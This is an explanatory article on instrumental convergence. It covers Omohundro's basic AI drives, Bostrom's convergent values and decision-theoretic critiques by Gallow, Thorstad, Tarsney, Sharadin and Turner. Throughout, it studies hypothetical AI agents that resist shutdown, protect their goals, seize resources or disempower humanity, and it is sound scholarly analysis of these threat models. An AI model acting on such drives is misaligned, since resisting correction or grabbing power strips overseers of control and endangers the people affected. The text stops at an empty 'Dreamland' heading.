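# The triviality dilemma against basic AI drives and instrumental convergence

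## Basic drives, instrumental convergence and the dilemma

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different aims would seek many of the same means, among them survival, resources and power. The idea entered the study of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who described a set of "basic AI drives" in 2008, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who gave the hypothesis its present name in 2012. The hypothesis suggests that an advanced AI system could become dangerous even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Critics have answered with what amounts to a dilemma. If the hypothesis means only that power and resources are useful, it is true nearly by definition and no cause for alarm. The alarming reading is that AI systems would take power at humanity's expense, and the arguments for the hypothesis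 do not establish that.

The terms "final goal" and "instrumental goal" come from ordinary reasoning about means and ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with its final goals. Instrumental goals can be easier to guess. For example, we can guess that a stranger with a car probably needs fuel without knowing where they are going.

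### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2009) deliberately chose a harmless-sounding example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture given in March 2008, argued that such a robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. It could do all this without malice or even a wish to live. The robot can't play chess without power, so its goal gives almost no value to a future in which someone unplugs it.

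The reasoning treats the robot as an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every outcome a number, and it always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome under that option. Suppose the robot would win 10,000 more games if it kept running and none after a shutdown, and that resistance has a one-in-five chance of success. Resisting is then worth 2,000 games and yielding is worth nothing. Any chance of success above zero would favour resistance, because the robot values only winning at chess. Now suppose its utility function also includes a penalty equal to 5,000 games for injuring a person, and that resistance would certainly injure the roboticist. Resisting is then worth minus 3,000 games, so the robot yields. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, likewise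 argues that the robot becomes a killer because its utility function puts no negative weight on murder.

Omohundro derived a family of drives from this starting point, which the 2013 essay sorts into four groups. Self-protective drives lead the robot to protect its hardware, its data and, above all, its utility function, since a robot that also cared about checkers would play less chess. Resource drives lead it to acquire computing power, energy, matter and money, even by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Efficiency drives lead it to get more out of the resources it already has. Self-improvement drives lead it to study and redesign itself and to remove its own irrationalities.

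These drives can conflict. A system that rewrites its own code may damage its goals, so Omohundro expected it to deliberate carefully before any such change. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues from this risk that an AI has a reason not to improve itself if it can foresee a misaligned successor and cannot yet align it. Whether an AI would self-improve then depends largely on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the danger and to align the result. Omohundro also allowed exceptions to the protection of goals. For example, an agent might change its utility function to favour retaliation even when retaliating harms the agent itself, and reveal the change to its rivals to make its threats credible.

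Omohundro argued that advanced systems would maximise expected utility, appealing to a theorem that began with John von Neumann. An agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can be exploited, losing resources without gaining anything it values. The lecture gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so spends time and energy travelling in circles. Competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix such flaws only where somebody is already exploiting them. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would look for all of them in advance and remove those that did not take too many resources to remove. Other writers doubt that this pressure would turn real systems into maximisers, but much of the later debate grants the premise.

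Omohundro also qualifies the claim. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, which Omohundro (2007) posted in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, he describes drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The significance of this qualification depends on what counts as counteracting. If a competing goal is enough, such as the penalty for injuring people, then the drives are defaults that a system with a rich set of goals might seldom act on, but if counteracting them takes expert and deliberate engineering, they are a serious hazard. Omohundro leaned towards the more worrying reading, and in the lecture he calls it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves. Yet in the 2013 essay he proposes putting prosocial terms into the utility function and building laws and enforcement around the systems, much as societies already do with people.

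### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired the argument with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal could in principle be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or decency. A superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, might therefore care only about counting grains of sand or computing digits of pi. Bostrom allows small exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid.

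The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely they are. Competent designers might know what goal they installed, and a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. In other cases, an observer cannot infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, and so cannot assume that a very intelligent system will be benevolent.

Instrumental convergence would let an observer predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goals. Bostrom named five convergent values: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals ("goal-content integrity"), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", though, because people don't normally speak of a drive to fill out a tax return, even if filing one is useful.

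The paper describes exceptions and drawbacks. Software that can duplicate itself may care little about the survival of any one copy. An agent with reliable advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes many resources to acquire or maintain, an agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Without efficient technology, an agent may gain too little from gathering more resources to justify the effort.

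Bostrom's boldest predictions concern the special case of a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Using self-replicating space probes, such an agent could colonise much of the observable universe after building a single successful probe, so even a marginal benefit could justify building one. Bostrom extends this reasoning to an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep spending resources on rechecking the count for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. He concludes that an agent whose only goal is to compute pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats, possibly including people.

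Bostrom's official statement of the thesis is a single sentence, and its wording has shaped the dispute. Bostrom writes that certain things are convergent because attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thus moves from a claim about what would help an agent to a prediction about what it will pursue.

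### Three claims under one name

Two philosophers, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divide the sentence at that word. Thorstad then adds a stronger claim, on the ground that neither half of Bostrom's sentence specifies how much power an agent would seek. That makes three:

- The usefulness claim: having power, resources and the like would help with a wide range of final goals. Gallow calls this the "convergent instrumental value thesis" and Thorstad calls it "Goal Realization".
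- The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue these things. This is Thorstad's "Goal Pursuit". Gallow's counterpart, the "instrumental convergence thesis" proper, is that pursuit would likely be rational for the agent, which comes to the same thing only if the agent does what is rational.
- The catastrophic pursuit claim: they would pursue these things to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad's name for it is "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", and Gallow has no separate term.

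The example of money shows how much the claims differ. Nearly everyone could use more money, but far fewer people try to become billionaires. Gallow does not try, because although the wealth might help, it is not worth the time and the attempt could well fail. Very few people would rob a bank. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Robbery stands in here for the catastrophic case of seeking permanent control over humanity, which is rarer still. Thorstad thinks most people would find that prospect unappealing as well as unrealistic.

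Let *B* be the benefit of having something, *p* the chance that an attempt to get it succeeds, and *C* the loss from making the attempt, all measured by the agent's own goals. The usefulness claim amounts to the claim that *B* is above zero for most goals. But pursuit is rational only if *pB* − *C* exceeds what the agent could get from its best alternative, and a positive *B* does not guarantee this. Omohundro's robot and Thorstad both have a use for money, but only the robot robs banks, because Thorstad's *C* includes harm to other people and the robot's does not. Whether a future AI system would resemble the robot or Thorstad depends on what else it wants and what else it could do.

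A defender may reply that for a superintelligence *p* would be high and *C* low, so the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim would be nearly the same. Gallow has met this reply in conversation and objects that a cost is just something an agent does not want. Assuming low costs therefore means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. The objection seems right about costs such as harm to others, which an agent that minds them cannot remove by becoming more skilled. It is less persuasive about the risk of failure, which greater ability should often reduce regardless of what the agent wants.

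The claims are easy to conflate, and people on several sides have done so. Gallow points to the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, which can mean that resources would help it or that seeking them would be rational. Speakers can defend the first, weaker meaning and then draw conclusions from the second. Thorstad quotes several later definitions of instrumental convergence that state only the usefulness claim, including one by the philosopher Leonard Dung. In a 2014 commentary on Bostrom, on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher turns the inference into a "basic rule" that whatever is likely to help agents reach their goals across a wide range of environments is likely to be a sub-goal of all of them. Danaher adds that costs can outweigh the benefits of better technology, but does not present this as an objection to the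 rule.

### The dilemma as an argument

Step by step, the objection runs as follows:

1. The usefulness claim is true, but nearly by definition, and on its own it gives no cause for alarm.
2. The pursuit claim does not follow from the usefulness claim, because pursuing something has costs and may fail.
3. The catastrophic pursuit claim does not follow from the pursuit claim, because an agent can seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity.
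4. Only the catastrophic pursuit claim would justify alarm.
5. No independent argument supports the catastrophic pursuit claim for the agents that people are likely to build.
6. Therefore instrumental convergence is either true but unalarming or alarming but unsupported.

This two-horned form is a reconstruction from points that different critics have made separately. Gallow comes closest to it, asking whether any version of the thesis is "both true and strong enough" to support Bostrom's conclusion, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Much of premise 1 also comes from Gallow, who observes that some definitions of power make the usefulness claim true but uninteresting. Premises 3 to 5 draw most on Thorstad, whose paper contains a different "two-horned dilemma",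 directed at a mathematical theorem about power-seeking.

A milder precursor of the dilemma appears in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). They split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with the drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain and found that the strong one needed extra assumptions. They called it "plausible but unproven" that AI systems would pursue resources dangerously, for instance by sacrificing human lives. Their distinction between "could" and "would" differs from the one between usefulness and pursuit. They still considered the weak claim a solid enough warning that any AI designer should keep it in mind.

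Premises 4 and 5 are the most open to challenge. Alarm may not require that a wide range of agents would pursue power catastrophically, since one sufficiently capable agent of the wrong kind could be enough. Premise 5 is a sweeping negative, so a single good argument about a realistic class of AI systems would refute it. Thorstad asserts only that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic pursuit claim. Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion is that the claim lacks support, and it could still be true.

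## Is it trivial that power and resources are useful?

On the first horn of the dilemma, the claim that power and resources are useful is true but trivial, because it is true nearly by definition. Some of the best evidence for this charge comes from people who take power-seeking AI seriously. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", because he uses "power" to mean roughly whatever tends to be useful, in a given environment, to many agents with different aims. Anything that most agents had no use for would therefore not count as power.

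That definition leaves open which things count as power, and Carlsmith appeals to observation to identify them. In one experiment, OpenAI had AI players learn hide-and-seek in a simulated world. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, but the players also learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, because these could decide a game. The usefulness of blocks for hiding doesn't follow from a definition. Similarly, the claim that money, energy or computing power would help most agents is about the world, even if the claim that *power* would help them is true by definition.

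Alexander Turner set out to prove mathematically that most goals favour seeking power. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019), he concedes a similar problem with one early theorem, which he calls "a bit tautological". The theorem related how much a set of possible futures contributes to an agent's power to how likely those futures are to be the best ones for a randomly chosen goal. But the contribution was itself weighted by that likelihood, so calculating the contribution required already knowing the likelihood.

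The same post describes a case in which seeking power is usually not the best choice, which would be impossible if power-seeking were rational by definition. A school-leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade-school graduates can still go to college, so trade school keeps all three careers open and gives more power in Turner's sense, the ability to achieve goals in general. Yet if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two-thirds of school-leavers should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them.

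### Cost-free birthday candles

Gallow argues that a defender can make the claim that power is useful safe from objection only by making it uninteresting. Suppose "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without any drawbacks. By definition, this ability helps with one's ends and is never a bad thing to have. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also never bad to have if they come without drawbacks, and that is no reason to expect superintelligent robots to hold candles or dance the Macarena.

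Power in this sense also depends on the agent's goals. An observer who doesn't know an AI's goals doesn't know what would count as power for it, and has no reason to think that more power for the AI would mean less for humanity.

Some writers instead define power as having more options. Gallow thinks this makes the claim that power is useful less trivial but also less clearly true. For example, a longer menu takes longer to read, and a person can rationally prefer a curated list. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment and damage relationships.

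Gallow calls the ambiguity in "will be incentivised" a motte-and-bailey, after a kind of castle whose defenders could retreat from an exposed courtyard, the bailey, to a fortified mound, the motte. The usefulness claim is the motte and the pursuit claim is the bailey.

Immediately after the remark about definitions, Carlsmith makes a claim of this kind: an agent with problematic objectives "will generally have incentives, other things equal", to gain power. The claim is partly defensible, because Carlsmith concedes with "other things equal" that something else could outweigh the incentive, and draws only a modest hypothesis from it. The hypothesis is that a system which pursues the wrong objectives in some circumstances would probably also seek power in unintended ways in at least some physically possible circumstances. One such situation would be enough to make the hypothesis true, and we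 can't tell from the usefulness of power how often a real system would meet one.

### Tarsney's random agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to show that a simple definition of power can still yield something worth knowing. He models an agent moving through a decision tree, where its choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. At each point, the agent has a menu of all the lotteries it could bring about by some strategy, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. The agent has more power when its menu is wider.

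To model ignorance of what the agent wants, Tarsney uses a "random agent", an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function. The rule that generates it must meet three conditions:

- It is symmetric: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- It is regular: it gives every range of possible utility assignments some chance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

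The agent settles ties at random. When it chooses between two positions, one more powerful than the other, power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. The result must hold for every rule that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests four ways in which one menu can be wider than another.

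| Power relation | The more powerful position's menu | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains the whole of the other menu and more | strict |
| Interiority | contains the other menu with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains the whole of the other menu and more, once we relabel the outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | contains the other menu with room to spare in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | strict |

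The inclusion result holds because a longer menu never makes the best available lottery worse, and for some agents it makes it better. Suppose one rail ticket is valid for Paris or Rome and another is valid for Paris, Rome or Oslo. If no two cities tie for first place, a random agent likes Oslo best one time in three and then takes the wider ticket. Otherwise the tickets are equally good and it picks at random, so it takes the wider ticket two times in three overall. The general proof works the same way. For any lottery found only on the wider menu, some utility function ranks it above everything on the narrower one. Small changes to that function preserve this ranking, and regularity guarantees that the resulting set of functions has nonzero probability.

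Interiority removes ties between the weaker and stronger positions. Suppose the weaker position offers only equal chances of three outcomes, which the agent values at 1, 0.5 and 0, so its expected utility is 0.5. The stronger position lets the agent move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Moving them from the worst outcome to the best raises its expected utility to 0.6. Any agent that is not indifferent among the outcomes can gain in the same way, by moving probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

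Relabelling lets Tarsney compare menus that concern different outcomes, but the result is weaker. In his example, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 makes the upper lottery identical to the first lower one, so the lower menu is wider. But the extra lottery only makes outcome 2 more likely, which appeals to agents who would go down anyway. Agents who prefer outcome 1 still go up, and an agent is equally likely to go either way. Permuted interiority restores strict convergence, because some agents who slightly preferred the other position will choose the wider menu if it extends beyond the relabelled narrower one in every direction.

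### Elementary but not empty

Tarsney quotes Gallow's charge of triviality and accepts that the first two results are elementary, but he argues that they are still interesting for two reasons. The first is that they imply a willingness to take risks to gain power. In the numerical example above, suppose that reaching the stronger position carries a risk *p* of ending up with the worst outcome (worth 0). The agent should take the risk if (1 − *p*) × 0.6 is greater than 0.5, which holds when *p* is below one in six. Under interiority, a random agent will, with probability 1, accept a small enough risk of this kind. Under inclusion, an agent may accept such a risk, but it would never take any risk to reach the less powerful position.

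This reason separates power from birthday candles, but only under interiority. A free box of candles also adds options to a menu, so the inclusion result covers candles as well as power, and Gallow's comparison holds for that result. The interiority result does set power apart, because many agents would have no use for candles and would take no risk to get them. However, a "small enough" risk could be tiny for an agent with little to gain from more power, and the theorem sets no lower limit on its size.

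Tarsney's other reason is that the results cover several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has a menu of one lottery. A surviving agent could (with some idealisation) get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others to choose from. Free information never shortens a menu, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. This is close to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. The argument for money, energy and computing power is less rigorous, since it assumes that they would help an agent with any end.

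All of this depends on the agent gaining options without losing any. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank a real agent's options. He defends them as idealisations, like the infinitely repeated games that economists study.

### No complete ranking

A better measure of power can't solve the problem by giving every position a score. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent, even in a modest sense that combines weak convergence for the ranking as a whole with strict convergence wherever it puts one position above another. This applies to a measure he suggests, which takes the highest probability that the agent could give each set of outcomes and averages over all the sets.

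The proof needs only two options, and three outcomes are enough to illustrate it. Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other two at 1/2 each. Option B lets it raise one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. Consider an agent with utilities (0, 1, 1), which Tarsney would call easy to please. Under A it removes the one bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. Under B it gets at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses A. A hard-to-please agent with utilities (1, 0, 0) gets 1/2 from A and 3/5 from B, so it chooses B.

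If nearly all agents are easy to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, a random agent almost certainly chooses A. If nearly all are hard to please, a random agent almost certainly chooses B. Both cases are compatible with symmetry, regularity and non-uniformity, so a ranking that puts either option first is wrong in one of them. For example, Tarsney's averaging score is higher for A (about 0.69) than for B (about 0.65), which is the wrong order if nearly all agents are hard to please.

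One of these agents wants the power to prevent the worst outcome, and the other wants the power to secure the best. Without some knowledge of which kind of agent is likely, there is no fact about which option most agents would take. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power built from first principles either leaves some positions unranked or fails to predict behaviour, although he expects convergence to be more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count convergence among several reasons to doubt that people will succeed in aligning AI with human values, but they agree that its exact force "remains under investigation". They suggest strengthening the argument with assumptions about the environment AI systems will operate in.

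Even where the results do apply, an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, but none has disempowered the others. On Turner's definition, an agent gains power by getting into a better expected position to achieve its goals. Thorstad similarly argues that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Tarsney finds it plausible that power becomes partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work.

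### What counts as promoting a goal?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises the opposite objection, that great resources are not obviously useful. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin reads Bostrom as relying on the premise that acting to acquire *extreme* levels of resources would promote almost any goal. Whether this is true depends on what it takes for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin tests the two families of answers in the philosophical literature and finds that neither supports the premise.

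On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the goal's probability above some baseline. The difficulty is choosing the baseline, which Sharadin illustrates with an academic called Artie:

- *Doing nothing.* Artie will get a job only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing guarantees success, but it can't raise his chances above those of doing nothing, so the account wrongly implies that it doesn't promote his goal.
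- *Not doing the action.* A letter to the department chair would guarantee Artie the job. If he didn't write it, he would write to the dean, which would also guarantee the job. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to the probability and again fails to count.
- *The probability just beforehand.* Artie will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure already stands at about 91%. Publishing sporadically would give him a 75% chance, against 0.1% if he published nothing. The account implies that sporadic publishing sets his goal back.

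Sharadin's remedy is to make promotion contrastive, so that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative action. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Bostrom's premise then has two readings. The first is that acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. This is true, but it is dangerous only if an agent has no third option, and Sharadin notes that a guaranteed basic income would provide one. The second is that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes most goals, which would be frightening if true, but many goals are not promoted this way. For example, an agent that wants a stick of gum can buy it as surely with one dollar as with a million, and an agent that wants to be middle class would fail if it became too rich.

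The gum example is persuasive partly because Sharadin wants the gum right now. Given time, an agent like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips could use any surplus to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded. A defender could also reply that an expected-utility maximiser needs no separate theory of promotion, since it compares its options, as Tarsney's agents do. But a defender who says this accepts Sharadin's main point that the usefulness of extreme resources depends on the alternatives and on what the agent wants.

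The other family of accounts appeals to fit, and holds that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal represents it as being. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes its goal with each grain it counts. Owning vast resources does not itself bring the count closer to completion, so on this account acquiring them promotes the goal only if the goal is partly about resources. This seems too strict as an account of means, which are often useful long before the world starts to resemble the end. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of fit usually add a probabilistic clause for this reason, but the clause brings back the problem of baselines and its contrastive remedy.

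Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as computing the digits of pi, for which more resources might always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. Even for an agent with such a goal, it may be better to have extreme resources than moderate ones, but not better to *pursue* them. Sharadin, for example, would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is typically harder, and it can fail in ways that are worse than any failure to get a moderate amount.

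## What can be predicted of an ideal agent with unknown goals?

The pursuit claim should be easiest to prove for perfectly rational agents, because they make no mistakes about what would serve their goals. If seeking resources is best for most goals, most such agents will seek them. Even among these agents, exceptions are easy to find. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk. One exception can't refute the pursuit claim, though, because the claim is about what is likely. Testing it requires a way to assign probabilities to goals.

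### Gallow's model

Gallow starts with a finite list of worlds, each a complete way that history might go. Each world *W* has a number *D*(*W*), which is higher the more *W* satisfies Sia's desires. Each act gives every world a probability, and Sia, like Omohundro's chess robot, chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Since we don't know the desires, Gallow treats them as random, under three conditions:

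- Equal expectations: our best estimate of *D*(*W*) is the same number, *μ*, for every world.
- Symmetry: *D*(*W*) is as likely to exceed *μ* by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Independence: learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. Reflecting every number in a set of desires around *μ*, so that a world valued at *μ* + 3 moves to *μ* − 3, reverses every preference. The three conditions make the reflected desires as probable as the originals, so for every possible Sia that would rather plunder than garden, an equally probable one would rather garden. The reflection also turns an easy-to-please agent into a hard-to-please one, so Gallow's conditions make the two types equally common, whereas Tarsney's allowed any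 mixture.

With three or more acts, the chances can differ. Gallow assumes that a full description of a world includes which act Sia chose, because an agent may care about the act itself. For example, an agent that loves computing pi may not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. Under this assumption, each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being the one Sia takes. The act must beat the *n* − 1 others, it beats each with probability 1/2, and beating one never makes it less likely to beat another. This lower bound is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four, and under 0.2% for ten.

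In a one-off choice, no act can have more than an even chance of being chosen either, because it must beat every rival and it beats any given rival only half the time. An observer who knows nothing about Sia's desires therefore can never say that Sia is more likely to seize power than to do something else in such a choice.

### Three biases

Some acts are still more likely than others, and the first bias Gallow finds is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose our uncertainty about how much Sia values a world follows the same bell curve for every world. An act that is certain to lead to one world has that world's utility, while the expected utility of an act that might lead to several is an average over them, which tends to be less extreme. The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain act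 and 1/2 for an even gamble over four worlds. An act with a wider spread is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If Sia must choose between one certain act and two such gambles, it takes the certain act about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. Gallow points out that Sia may leave more to chance by improving its own mind, because it can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded. The bias also only makes some acts more likely than others, and those acts may still be unlikely. For example, a person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

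The second bias, towards keeping one's present desires, supports Bostrom more directly. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it cares only about the prizes, then under half of all possible desires it prefers *b* and so prefers to keep its desires, and under the other half it is indifferent between keeping and changing them. If Sia also cares whether its desires change, there are three worlds to compare, one in which they change and two in which they don't. When we are equally uncertain about how Sia values each world, the probability that it most prefers one in which its desires don't change is 2/3.

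Gallow accepts that this could make Sia resist a shutdown meant to change its desires. It doesn't follow that Sia would eliminate humans, because they might help with its desires in some ways even if they threatened them in others. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation, because an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it and so can't be failing to take the means to it. Their argument concerns what rationality forbids, but an agent that judges every change beforehand by its present desires would still usually keep those desires.

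The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow illustrates it with a game called "Take or Wait". Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, Sia gets the last if it refuses the other nine, and we are equally uncertain about how much it wants each one. A forward-looking Sia knows that if it waits, it will end up with its favourite of the remaining nine. It therefore takes the first prize only if that is its favourite of all ten, so it takes the prize with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10.

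Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan ahead, but the bias doesn't depend on who is right. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what its later self will want to do and chooses its first step accordingly. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best. In Take or Wait, a resolute Sia has ten plans to choose from and only one takes the first prize, so the probability of taking it is again 1/10. In other games, the size of the bias can differ between sophisticated and resolute agents.

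### Russian roulette

A bias towards later choices can make Sia more likely to risk death, even though it must survive to make those choices. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. One plan takes the safe option immediately and ten begin by pulling the trigger, so a resolute Sia that was equally likely to adopt any plan would begin by pulling the trigger ten times out of eleven. Pulling the trigger is more likely because it can lead to more choices, even though only the safe option guarantees survival.

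A defender can fairly object that the game is contrived, because choosing safety in it leaves no further choices, whereas staying alive usually leads to more. Gallow replies that everything then depends on which decisions Sia will face, and that there is no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions. The example shows that rationality and random desires are not enough to predict self-preservation, but it doesn't show that self-preservation would be unlikely in the environments where people would use an AI system.

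Gallow is similarly cautious about whether the third bias threatens humanity. Humans might shut Sia down, which would end its choices, but Sia might also face fewer choices in a future without humans, because dealing with other agents requires decisions.

### A model without resources

In an online discussion of a draft of Gallow's paper, one reader objected that none of its models contains an act resembling resource acquisition. Resources are useful because they improve what an agent can do later, and the result about equal preferences applies to complete plans rather than first steps. In Take or Wait, for example, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

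The reader proposed a different model, in which a thousand numbers describe the world and Sia has a million turns to edit them. An ordinary edit changes one number by 0.01. If Sia spends its first turn improving its technology, each later edit can change a number by 0.1. The technology doesn't increase the number of acts available, so the bias towards more choices doesn't apply. The reader still expected most random goals to favour the technology, because it gives more control over the world.

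Gallow replied that the results were meant to cover every decision, not one scenario, and invited critics of how the model samples desires to suggest a better method. Whether Sia is especially likely to choose the technology does depend on the sampling. If Sia values each complete history independently of the others, and we are equally uncertain about the value of each, then the technology is no more likely than any other first move, because equally many histories begin with each move. Bigger edits help only if Sia values similar worlds similarly, so that moving a number a long way in a good direction is worth more than moving it a little.

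Most recognisable goals have this structure. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, gives similar values to worlds with similar numbers of them. Gallow's independence condition removes much of what makes resources useful, even though it looks neutral, so the objection seriously limits what we can learn from the model about realistic goals. But a defender who uses this objection to predict that Sia will seek resources has to say which worlds Sia would treat as similar, and so can't claim to assume nothing about what Sia wants.

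### Counting rewards

The best-known attempt to prove that power-seeking is typical, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021), counts goals differently. Thorstad gives a simplified account of it. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits, with a discount factor, *γ*, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent always follows a policy that is best for its rewards, although later work extends the approach to agents that are not optimal.

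Suppose a far-sighted agent has three possible end states, each permanent. One is shutdown. If the agent stays on, it can choose between the other two, the left room and the right room. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so staying on is best in four cases out of six. This is the same calculation as a game of Take or Wait with three prizes.

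Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as (1 − *γ*)/*γ* times the expected value of *V*\* − *R*, where *V*\* is the total discounted reward of the best policy from that state onwards and *R* is the reward for the state itself. Subtracting *R* limits power to what the agent can still achieve, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. If the six orderings are equally likely, shutdown has a power of 2, the average reward. Staying on has a power of 8/3, because the better of the two rooms is worth 2 in two orderings and 3 in the other four.

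The general theorem compares the futures that an agent can reach from two states. If those from the first state include a relabelled copy of those from the second, the first has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. A companion result shows that moving to the first state is also at least as likely to be optimal for most of them, provided that the agent can't reach the two regions by any other first move. To define "most", we take any probability distribution over rewards, shuffle the rewards among the states, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. An agent certain to have rewards of 3 for shutdown and 1 and 2 for the rooms will always shut down, but the theorem still applies to it, because four of the six shuffled versions would stay on.

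Even a prediction that agents will avoid shutdown would not establish the catastrophic pursuit claim. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but Thorstad finds little argument for this step. Resistance to shutdown normally comes later in the case for AI risk, to explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them. It doesn't explain why the system would try to do so.

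### Dreamland

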